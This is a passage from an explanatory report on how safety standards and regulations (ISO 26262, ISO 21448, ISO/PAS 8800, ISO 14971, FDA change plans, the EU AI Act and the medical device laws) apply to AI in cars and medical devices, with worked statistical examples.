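| Limits of the camera and radar | ISO 21448 | The team knows what low sun or heavy spray does to them |
| Complete function on the road | ISO 21448 | The remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion |

### Why test driving is not enough

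The team might hope to skip most of this work by driving the finished car until the results speak for themselves. The difficulty is the number of hours. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the team needs a test so long that a car failing at that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing it:

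e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a limit of one failure per million hours, the required test time T is about 3 million hours. A hundred cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to reach it. One failure during that time would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. If the team retrained the network during the test, it would have to start again or argue that the earlier hours still counted.

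Werling and colleagues call this problem the "Approval Trap" and propose collecting data on the parts of a system instead of the whole. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of three different sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. A Bayesian estimate, which allows for the small sample, puts their miss probabilities at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, roughly a hundred times as much data.

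Most of that saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Suppose all three fail together once in 10,000 encounters, perhaps because a parked lorry hides the pedestrian. The true failure probability would then be about ten times the estimate, and the 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such failure. Werling and colleagues assume independence only in a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for sensors that perform badly at the same time.

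Test records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider logs that count failures but do not record their type. Four failures in 50,000 decisions could be four ghost brakings, four missed hazards or a mixture. The paper shows mathematically that assessors who try to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

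Even a detailed log may not show what type of failure occurred. If the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the model they use for this.

### Battery charge estimation

RISE's team applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the software reports too little charge, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The team left out ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors such as cameras.

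Their design puts a "safety cage" around the neural network. A simple conventional monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks any of the network's estimates that could lead to overheating. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. The team assigned each sensor failure listed in ISO 26262, such as a signal that sticks at one value, to the monitor, the network or both.

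They then tested a network that other researchers had built and trained on six discharge cycles. They forced single bits of its voltage, current or temperature readings to stay at 0 or 1, and compared the resulting estimates with the originals. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors. Some faults changed the temperature readings more than any other input but had the least effect on the estimate, so the size of an input error did not reliably predict its effect on the estimate. One voltage fault had no significant effect until the charge fell below about 44%, so a test using only a well-charged battery would have missed it.

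The experiments support using a monitor, but the team left testing the monitor itself for later work. They did not set a limit on acceptable estimation errors, so their results do not show whether this estimator would be safe in a car. They also plan to study other sensor failures and whether training on faulty data makes the network more robust.

### Hands-off driving

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm studied a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, though they must still supervise. The hazard is that the car offers the feature on a similar road next to the motorway, where it cannot steer safely.

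The ISO 26262 analysis gave S2, E2 and C2, a sum of 6, so the function was rated QM, and many engineers would have stopped there. The ISO 21448 analysis gave the same severity and controllability, but because both were above zero, the team had to assess the remaining risk. The outcomes differ because low exposure, meaning the low probability of being on such a road, kept the ASIL down but did not make the hazard easier for a driver to handle.

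The team traced the hazard to a possible learning problem in the software that recognises the road, and derived nine requirements for it. For example, the software must combine GPS, camera and radar data, and if its confidence that the car is on a permitted road falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds. The software must also be at least 99% accurate, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

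One part of that last requirement is much stricter than the other. The software has to compute its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each computation counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, so only the limit of one error matters, unless the team meant to count something else.

Abbaspour and colleagues also mention a possible target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so to meet the target, at most one in 1,000 false classifications could lead to an undesired event. They propose to measure this and tighten the requirements if the risk is too high, but have not done so. They present the requirements as a proof of concept. They also assumed that the original risk was unacceptable instead of measuring it. Their example is still a good argument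 against treating QM as proof that an AI component needs no safety analysis.

### Where the error rates come from

The invented target for the braking function was easy to divide between a camera and a radar. For self-driving cars, Werling and colleagues found that the standards lack this step of dividing the target. ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's risk target down into performance figures for components, but it only mentions the statistical methods needed.

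They don't think the problem arises when a driver supervises. In a lane-keeping system, for example, a simple limiter can prevent violent steering, and the driver can correct gentler mistakes. The manufacturer might then accept one failure per 1,000 hours, which it can demonstrate in about 3,000 hours without a failure. Pedestrian braking is harder because the driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian but not for sudden hard braking, and a limiter that made all braking gentle would defeat the system's purpose.

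BMW's remedy for automated driving is to calculate the risk from the bottom up:

1. Set an acceptable level of risk for the vehicle.
2. Identify the scenarios in which it could cause harm.
3. Design a system with redundant parts whose uncertainties engineers can measure.
4. Collect data on those uncertainties and on traffic, weather and other conditions.
5. Simulate large numbers of random variations of each scenario and estimate the total risk.
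6. Find out which uncertainties contribute most, improve the design and repeat.

An error rate for the AI component is acceptable if the simulated risk of the whole car stays below the limit. A team can therefore use the simulation to compare how much a better camera or a better radar would reduce that risk.

BMW used this framework to develop its eyes-off system and get it approved, which is stronger evidence that the framework is practical than a worked example would be. However, the system operates only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where pedestrians are rare. The published examples use simplified numbers, so outsiders cannot check the risk estimate. The estimate also depends on the simulation, and more simulated driving will not reveal any type of scenario its designers forgot.

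### Cars that drive themselves

The industry describes automation in levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the car drives but may prompt the driver to take over, and at Level 4 it needs no driver within its permitted area or conditions. ISO/TS 5083 provides guidance for Levels 3 and 4. According to ISO, it covers safe design, verification and validation, and activities after deployment. It addresses the whole driving system, so it can supply the hazard analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out.

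ANSI/UL 4600 concerns the safety case for an autonomous product. It gives developers and assessors a structure for examining the evidence, including evidence that the vehicle can cope when its main system fails, but it does not prescribe a design. Teams can use ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to produce evidence, and UL 4600 to check for gaps in the argument based on that evidence.

Removing the driver also undermines the integrity levels, because ISO 26262 defines controllability in terms of the driver's reactions. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, by engineers from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and elsewhere, proposes two additions. Transferability measures how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. Predictability measures how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. The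 paper also compares the transferability claimed for a design with what tests support in particular conditions. For example, a truck designed to pull over after a fault cannot do so if roadworks block the hard shoulder. The paper sets no pass marks for either measure and offers both as supplements for standards bodies to consider.

### The UN rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the forum voted separately on two matching texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including European countries and Japan, recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement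 that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition. The secretary of GRVA, the working party that drafted the rules, expected them to enter into force in January 2027.

The new global rules for driverless vehicles require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to keep monitoring its vehicles after the sale. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The drafters relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Work done under the ISO standards can presumably serve as evidence for many of these requirements. The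 rules do not cover driver assistance, so pedestrian braking in an ordinary car remains under separate regulations, such as UN Regulation No. 152.

National rules will still differ. China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told GRVA that the national rules would build on the UN draft but add more detail. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until July 2027. The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars to vehicle-approval law.

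The drafters are already preparing changes to the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists a mandate for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 had no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Approval authorities could fill such gaps differently, which would be a problem because the agreement obliges countries to accept each other's decisions. To encourage consistent interpretation, GRVA's experts have drafted a guidance document after working through nearly 60 requests for changes. They hope the World Forum will adopt it in March 2027.

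In discussions of the amendments, the Netherlands has also proposed that manufacturers set up an AI management system aligned with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would then not have to re-approve every model update. They would also depend more on the manufacturer's own checks, so the quality of the audits would matter more.

Japan has asked the group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. These systems make it harder to assign a standard to each component. In the braking function, engineers can measure how often the network misses a pedestrian and set a limit on that rate. An end-to-end model may never produce a list of pedestrians, so engineers may have nothing to measure between the camera image and the movement of the car. Japan also warned that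 investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the problems first, then discussing whether such systems need their own requirements before drafting amendments.

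## How do medical device makers combine the rules for AI?

The car industry wrote a separate document for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, while medical device makers have mostly kept their older standards and added guidance on applying them to trained models. A typical product is software that marks suspected tumours on mammograms (breast X-rays). A radiologist looks at each image and its marks, then decides whether to call the patient back. The software's maker works to the same three standards as a maker of computer-controlled infusion pumps, and must also follow device law and AI law in each market.

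### Three standards with separate jobs

| Standard | What it governs | What the maker of the tumour detector might keep on file |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | The company's quality system | A procedure for approving hospitals that supply training images |
| ISO 14971 | Risks from the device | An estimate of how often the software contributes to a missed cancer |
| IEC 62304 | Developing and maintaining software | Tests and version records for the code that loads each image |

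ISO 13485 is the medical counterpart of ISO 9001, with more emphasis on meeting regulations. It covers design, purchasing, complaints and corrective action. In February 2026 the 2016 edition became the core of US quality rules for devices, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had incorporated it by reference. ISO 13485 lacks the headings that ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 share, so a company that wants a single system for quality and AI has to match more of the requirements itself.

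ISO 14971 uses the definitions of harm and risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51. A manufacturer identifies the hazards, estimates each risk, decides whether it is acceptable and reduces it if not. Safe design again comes before protective measures, and warnings come last. After the sale, the manufacturer keeps checking its estimates against what happens in use. The manufacturer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the standard doesn't limit, for example, how many tumours an AI device may miss.

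Under IEC 62304, the maker puts its software in one of three classes. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk. Class B software could contribute to a minor injury, and Class C software to a serious injury or death. When choosing the class, the maker has to assume the software will fail. The tumour detector would probably be in Class C, which calls for the most detailed design records and tests.

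IEC 62304 also requires the company to list the outside software it builds on, with version numbers and known faults. The library that runs the neural network belongs on that list. A pretrained network from another company arguably does too, but it won't come with a list of its faults, such as the kinds of tumour it misses.

These standards overlap less than the ones for cars. IEC 62304 has no method of its own for judging harm and requires the manufacturer to use ISO 14971, which is the kind of cross-reference Guide 51 recommends. But none of the three explains how to judge a set of training images.

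### Reading ISO 14971 for machine learning

In 2019 AAMI, the US body for device standards, and Britain's BSI recommended developing guidance on applying ISO 14971 to AI. AAMI published a first version in 2022 and a fuller one, AAMI TIR34971, in 2023. BSI publishes the same guide under the name BS/AAMI 34971.

The guide follows the steps of ISO 14971 in order and describes what can go wrong with a trained model at each of them. For the tumour detector, that could mean the following:

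| Step in ISO 14971 | Added concern for machine learning | Possible finding for the tumour detector |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the team | Knowledge of data as well as medicine | Nobody on the team knows how the hospitals labelled their images |
| Identify hazards | Poor data, bias, overfitting, too much trust in the output | All the cancers came from one hospital, so the model may have learned to recognise its scanner |
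| Estimate risks | Errors that concentrate in one group of patients | The model misses far more tumours in dense breast tissue |
| Reduce risks | Better data, or limits on use | The software rejects images from scanners that nobody has tested |
| Monitor after sale | Changes in patients, equipment or clinical practice | A new scanner setting makes images brighter and raises the number of false alarms |

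An average can hide the problem with dense tissue. If the model finds 92% of tumours in nine-tenths of patients and 72% in the rest, it finds 90% overall. A team that checks only the overall figure would approve the model.

Too much trust in the output is a less familiar hazard, but it fits easily into the older method. ISO 14971 allows a team to split a risk into the probability that a dangerous situation arises and the probability that it then causes harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software misses 10% of cancers and that radiologists miss 20% of those. In 30% of the cases that both miss, the delay causes serious harm. Among 1,000 women with cancer, the number harmed is:

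1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 6

Now suppose radiologists come to rely on the software and look less carefully at unmarked images, so that they miss half of the cancers the software misses. The number harmed rises to 15, although the model hasn't changed. Better training data would help, but so would showing the software's marks only after the radiologist has recorded a first opinion.

The case for a guide instead of a new standard was strong. The steps in ISO 14971 work for any technology, and regulators already accepted the results. A separate standard for AI risks could have left companies with two risk files and two sets of criteria for acceptable risk for the same device. Engineers lacked knowledge of how trained models fail, which a guide can supply. Committees can also update a guide without reopening the standard used for all medical devices.

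The disadvantage is that a guide contains no requirements. A manufacturer can ignore TIR34971 and still claim to follow ISO 14971, and an assessor who thinks the manufacturer overlooked a bias in the data has to base the objection on ISO 14971 itself. The guide is also provisional, much like an ISO Technical Report, because AAMI issues technical information reports (TIRs) when an industry needs information quickly, even if experts may have to revisit it. ISO has since started work on a Technical Specification on the subject, ISO/TS 24971-2.

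### What FDA recognition does

FDA's list of recognised standards gives each standard's edition and shows whether FDA accepts all or only part of it. A manufacturer that declares conformity to a recognised standard can usually submit less detail on the points the standard covers, but it still has to show that the device is safe and effective in every other respect. For instance, a declaration of conformity to IEC 62304 helps show that the company developed its software carefully, but the company needs other evidence that the software finds tumours.

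When FDA recognises a new edition of a standard, it normally sets a date until which it will accept the old one. For ISO 14971, companies could use the 2007 edition until December 2022, about three years after FDA recognised its successor. FDA also recognises some guides, including AAMI's TIR57 on security risks, although guides have no pass/fail criteria for a reviewer to check.

In October 2021, FDA and the Canadian and British regulators also published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Two of them are that test data should be independent of training data and that companies should study how well the doctor and the model perform together. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) issued its own version in January 2025. These principles are much shorter than TIR34971 and set no requirements. They are useful mainly as an early indication of what reviewers in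 several countries will ask about.

### Approving future updates in advance

A US device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model may well be such a change, and a company that wants to improve its model twice a year can't easily make a new submission each time. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

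FDA's guidance for AI devices, first finalized in December 2024, divides a predetermined change control plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

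Suppose FDA has cleared version 1 of the tumour detector. On a test set kept apart from development, version 1 found 900 of 1,000 cancers and raised false alarms for 400 of 5,000 healthy women. Suppose also that the company's plan allows two retrainings a year and two additional scanner models. The company must compare each new version with version 1 on the test set. The 95% confidence intervals for the differences must rule out a drop of more than 2 percentage points in the share of cancers found and a rise of more than 1 point in the false alarm rate.

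| Proposed change | Inside the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same network on more mammograms | Yes, if it passes | The plan describes this change and its tests |
| Accept images from a scanner named in the plan | Yes, if it also passes on images from that scanner | FDA reviewed the test method |
| Accept images from any other scanner | No | The plan does not cover it |
| Allow a rise of 2 points in false alarms | No | This changes the plan itself |
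| Look for lung tumours | No | This is a new intended use |
| Clear some images without a radiologist | No | This changes the software's role in diagnosis |

If a change falls outside the plan, the ordinary rules apply again. Some small changes need only an entry in the company's records, but the last two changes in the table would certainly need a new submission.

Now the company retrains the model. The new version finds 30 cancers that version 1 missed and misses 20 that version 1 found, a gain of 1 percentage point. Because both versions read the same images, the uncertainty depends mainly on how often they disagree. The 95% interval extends to either side of the difference by roughly:

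1.96 × √(30 + 20) / 1,000 = 1.4 percentage points

The true change therefore probably lies between a loss of 0.4 points and a gain of 2.4, and the new version passes this test.

Among the healthy women, the new version raises 140 false alarms that version 1 did not and avoids 100 that version 1 raised, a net increase of 0.8 points. The interval extends 0.6 points either way, so the true increase could be as high as 1.4 points. Because that is over the 1-point limit, the company can't release the update under the plan, even though the update seems to find more cancers and the measured increase is below the limit.

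The company can retrain the model again or ask the FDA to approve this version separately. A larger test set might have shown that an increase of 0.8 points is below the limit, but with the same rate of disagreement it would need images from about 46,000 healthy women.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a version passes by luck. A version that is exactly at the limit has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests ten such versions on independent data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A good protocol therefore limits how often the company may use the test set, or requires it to add new images.

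Comparing each update with version 1 also matters, because if the share of cancers found could fall by 2 percentage points with each update, five updates could lower it by 10 points without breaking a rule. US law addresses a related problem. A company can win clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but if the existing device has a change plan, the company must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan.

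The three standards still apply when a company has an approved plan. For every update, the company records the design change under ISO 13485, reviews its risk estimates under ISO 14971 and repeats the relevant software tests under IEC 62304. It can use the same test report for all three standards and the FDA plan.

### One device under two EU laws

In the EU, the tumour detector falls under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). A parallel law, the IVDR, covers laboratory tests. Both divide devices into four classes by risk. For all but the lowest-risk products, an independent company called a notified body has to check the manufacturer's work before they can be sold.

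In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents national authorities, and the EU's AI Board endorsed guidance on how EU medical device laws combine with the AI Act. The guidance, numbered both MDCG 2025-6 and AIB 2025-1, is not legally binding, and the MDCG (2025) intends to keep updating it.

A medical device counts as a high-risk AI system under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if the AI is itself a device or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess the device. Most AI devices, including the tumour detector, meet both conditions. A Class I app usually does not, because its maker can certify it without a notified body. Although the device class decides whether the AI Act treats a product as high-risk, high-risk status does not move a device into a higher class.

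If a hospital builds a tumour detector for its own patients and meets the requirements for in-house devices, the second condition is not met, because no notified body is involved. The software is therefore not high-risk under the Act, although an identical commercial product would be. The MDCG says further guidance on in-house AI will follow because of the risks.

For high-risk devices, the manufacturer can run one quality system for both laws. The AI Act lists at least thirteen things a quality system has to cover, and the manufacturer can add the missing ones, such as data governance and automatic logging, to its existing system. The Act also calls for a single set of technical documentation. For the tumour detector, one file could hold the clinical evidence, the risk analysis, the description of the training data and the test results. The notified body then checks that the device meets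 the AI Act's requirements during the ordinary device assessment.

For medium-risk devices, the notified body examines only a sample of the files before it issues a certificate, and the same sampling rules apply to high-risk AI. A company with several similar AI products could therefore receive a certificate after the notified body had studied the documentation for only one.

Manufacturers also cannot combine the files just by copying them. The European Commission has cited European editions of ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 under device law, so following them gives a presumption of conformity with that law but not with the AI Act. The Act also requires manufacturers to consider fundamental rights, whereas ISO 14971 covers injury and damage. A team that only reused its ISO 14971 analysis could easily overlook a loss of privacy that injures nobody.

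The rules on human oversight are easier to combine. A manufacturer can treat a stop button as a risk control and apply the familiar order of safe design first, then protective measures, then safety information. But more human control is not always safer. In the MDCG's example, the software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let a person interrupt a critical step if this would leave the patient at risk.

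The two laws also use different words for the people who work with a device. Under device law, a "user" is any healthcare professional or lay person who uses it. Under the AI Act, a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

| Person or organisation | User? | Deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist employed by a hospital | Yes | Normally no, because the hospital is |
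| Hospital | No | Yes |
| Dermatologist with a private practice | Yes | Yes |
| Patient who checks a mole with an app at home | Yes | No |

Deployers have legal duties, such as monitoring the system and reporting problems to the manufacturer. If a manufacturer replaced "user" with "deployer" throughout its file, it might write instructions for hospital managers and forget to test whether a patient can understand the app. It should keep both words and decide who needs each instruction. "Manufacturer" causes less trouble, because for AI devices the guidance treats it as equivalent to the AI Act's "provider".

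The guidance has no general precedence rule like the one in ISO/PAS 8800, and a device maker has to comply fully with both laws.

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a separate concept from the changes that device law regulates. If the maker of the tumour detector retrains it, the company may have to determine whether the update counts as a regulated change under each law.

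The Act has an option similar to the US plan. Changes that the manufacturer specifies in advance and the notified body assesses with the original device do not count as substantial modifications. The MDCG concludes that they shouldn't count as changes to the certified device under device law either. The guidance describes this option for systems that continue to learn after the sale, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that changes only when the company retrains it. In June 2025, the IMDRF was still developing guidance on change plans, which the MDCG expected to form the basis for EU guidance.

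### Should devices leave the AI Act's direct requirements?

The AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Its requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, which include the MDR and the IVDR. Products covered by Section B laws, such as cars, get most of their AI requirements through their own sector's rules. EU institutions have spent the past year arguing about whether to move medical devices from Section A to Section B.

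| Date | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | The AI Act places devices in Section A | Adopted |
| December 2025 | The Commission proposes moving them to Section B, in a reform of device law | Proposed |
| March 2026 | Parliament votes for the same move, in a separate package of AI Act amendments | Dropped in negotiations |
| May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree to keep devices in Section A | Agreed |
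| 3 December 2026 | Parliament's health committee adopts its position on the reform of device law | A committee position, with the full Parliament still to vote |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023) mainly aims to reduce the burden of device law, but one of its articles also amends the AI Act's list. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that this change would exempt AI devices from most of the Act. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the Commission would later add AI requirements to device law through additional legal acts.

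The quicker attempt was through a package called the Digital Omnibus. On 26 March the European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments to it that included moving devices to Section B. The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, wanted devices to stay in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that their position prevailed in a deal on 7 May, which also postponed the high-risk requirements for devices until August 2028.

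MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, argues that the AI Act duplicates what they already do. Its article *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that looks for cancer in tissue samples. The software's maker already has to show that it is clinically valid and monitor it after the sale, so MedTech Europe argues that a separate conformity procedure for the AI would add work without another meaningful safety check. The article applies the same reasoning to glucose monitors that use AI.

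This argument overstates the duplication in one respect, because the AI Act does not require a separate conformity procedure for devices. The notified body checks both sets of requirements together, and the manufacturer can keep one file. The stronger complaint is that a small company has to follow two sets of definitions, two tests for a significant change and possibly guidance from two groups of officials, even if they change nothing about the product.

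Opponents of the move think patients would lose protection. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations, and that copying AI requirements into device law would not close the gap. Organisations representing European doctors and hospitals were also concerned about a gap. Critics also cited a finding by TÜV AI.Lab, a venture of German testing companies, that 11 of the 12 sector laws it examined contain no AI-specific requirements.

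DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, replied that this finding describes the present, and that the move would add the missing requirements to each sector's law. Both sides may be right, since they disagree largely about timing. The MDCG accepts that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. There would be a gap if devices left the AI Act before the Commission had written replacement rules, but if equally strict rules came first, patients would lose little and companies would have one law to read. Trevino reports that even MedTech Europe has complained that the Commission's draft isn't clear enough on this point.

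The May deal contains a more cautious remedy for duplication. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* allows limits on specific AI Act duties where a sector law in Section A provides equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the acts needed to do this. The Council of the EU (2026) says the aim is to reduce burdens and duplication while preserving the Act's level of protection. In effect, the Commission has to match the AI Act's duties to those in device law and remove only the ones already covered. This takes longer than moving a whole sector, but it keeps any duty that device law lacks.

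The reform of device law has reopened the question. On 30 September, as EU health ministers met in Dublin, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, published by the association of German testing bodies, TÜV-Verband, warned of a "Sektor-Exit", in which the whole medical sector would leave the AI Act on the pretext of cutting bureaucracy. Some of TÜV-Verband's members earn money by assessing devices, so it has a commercial interest in keeping independent checks, just as manufacturers have one in reducing them.

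Its concern about checks has some basis in the proposal. In some cases, the European Commission would let a notified body examine the documentation of one representative device for a company's entire portfolio. Audits could take place every two years if there are no safety problems. Some software would also move to a lower risk class. Software that moved to Class I and no longer needed a notified body would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act, even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

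The Commission estimates that the reform would save more than €3 billion a year, but this figure covers the whole package and does not show how much manufacturers would save if the AI Act's requirements no longer applied to them directly. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered one unnecessary for targeted simplification.

Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband warned again that day about exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B. Trevino expected the full Parliament to vote around the new year. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text before anything changes.

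For now, the maker of the tumour detector has to plan for the AI Act's direct requirements in August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that a single route through device law would depend on the final text, and on further legal acts and harmonised standards being ready in time. The maker can safely start on work that either outcome is likely to require, such as records of its training data, separate results for different groups of patients and a plan for retraining. It has less reason to spend money now on a detailed index of AI Act articles, which the reform could make obsolete.

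## What happened when EU law came to depend on unfinished AI standards?

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. A tumour detector must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act sets no limit on missed tumours and no method for counting them. EU lawmakers left these details to harmonised standards. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, none of those standards existed, and by late October 2026 the Commission had approved only one.

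### How the law uses standards

The EU has written product laws this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The law contains only "essential requirements", and standards supply the technical details. For high-risk AI, the process has five steps:

1. The Act sets essential requirements on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.
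2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on those subjects.
3. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts each standard, and national members comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.
5. A company that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof to any authority that thinks the product breaks the law, according to guidance from the European Commission. An annex to each cited standard gives companies an official mapping from its clauses to the articles of the Act. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after a standard is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

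Harmonised standards remain voluntary. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which later became the first cited standard, lists the alternatives: common specifications from the Commission, other standards, or the company's own technical solution. In the draft's example, a maker of AI fall detectors uses its own technique after an in-depth risk assessment. That is legal, but without the presumption of conformity, the company has to persuade the authorities that its product complies.

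Missing standards also make it more expensive to bring some products to market. Certain product laws let a manufacturer that has followed harmonised standards certify its own product instead of paying a notified body. If the product contains high-risk AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows this only if the manufacturer has also followed harmonised standards or common specifications for all of the Act's technical requirements. Until those documents exist, the manufacturer needs the notified body.

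### How the standards fell behind

The Commission sent its first request on 22 May 2023, a year before the Act was final, so JTC 21 began writing standards for a law that was still changing. The original deadline was April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of individual standards and how they fitted together.

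After CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline, the Commission issued a new request on 23 June 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets the new deadline at 31 August 2025, although some accounts put it in August 2026. The two organisations missed the August 2025 deadline too. It fell less than ten weeks after the request, which also gave them two months to update their work programme, so the plan could have arrived about a week before the standards were due.

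The Commission said the delay arose because the subject was new and technically complex, but its own conditions probably contributed. Its request allowed JTC 21 to use ISO and IEC standards only if they were compatible with the Act's definitions, aims and requirements, so JTC 21 could not simply adopt the standards that the international AI committee had already finished.

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up delayed AI standards through measures they called exceptional and temporary. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, the members could skip the formal vote that normally follows. The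 boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

Under this procedure, JTC 21 saves the comments from the enquiry for the next edition and starts preparing it immediately after publication of the first. The first editions will formally be full European Standards, but they will resemble the provisional documents of ISO and IEC because the committee already intends to replace them. Once the Commission cites them, however, they will have a legal effect that an ISO Publicly Available Specification lacks.

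The first high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package. European Parliament Research dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May, but the text in the Official Journal is dated 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| High-risk systems | Example | Original date | New date |
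|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I | The tumour detector | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For some products the postponement will last much longer. If a company puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Selling a single unit by then qualifies the whole model. A manufacturer that lawfully sells its first tumour detector in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Each month of delay gives companies time to add more models to this group. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

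### EN 18286, the first standard to be cited

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector.

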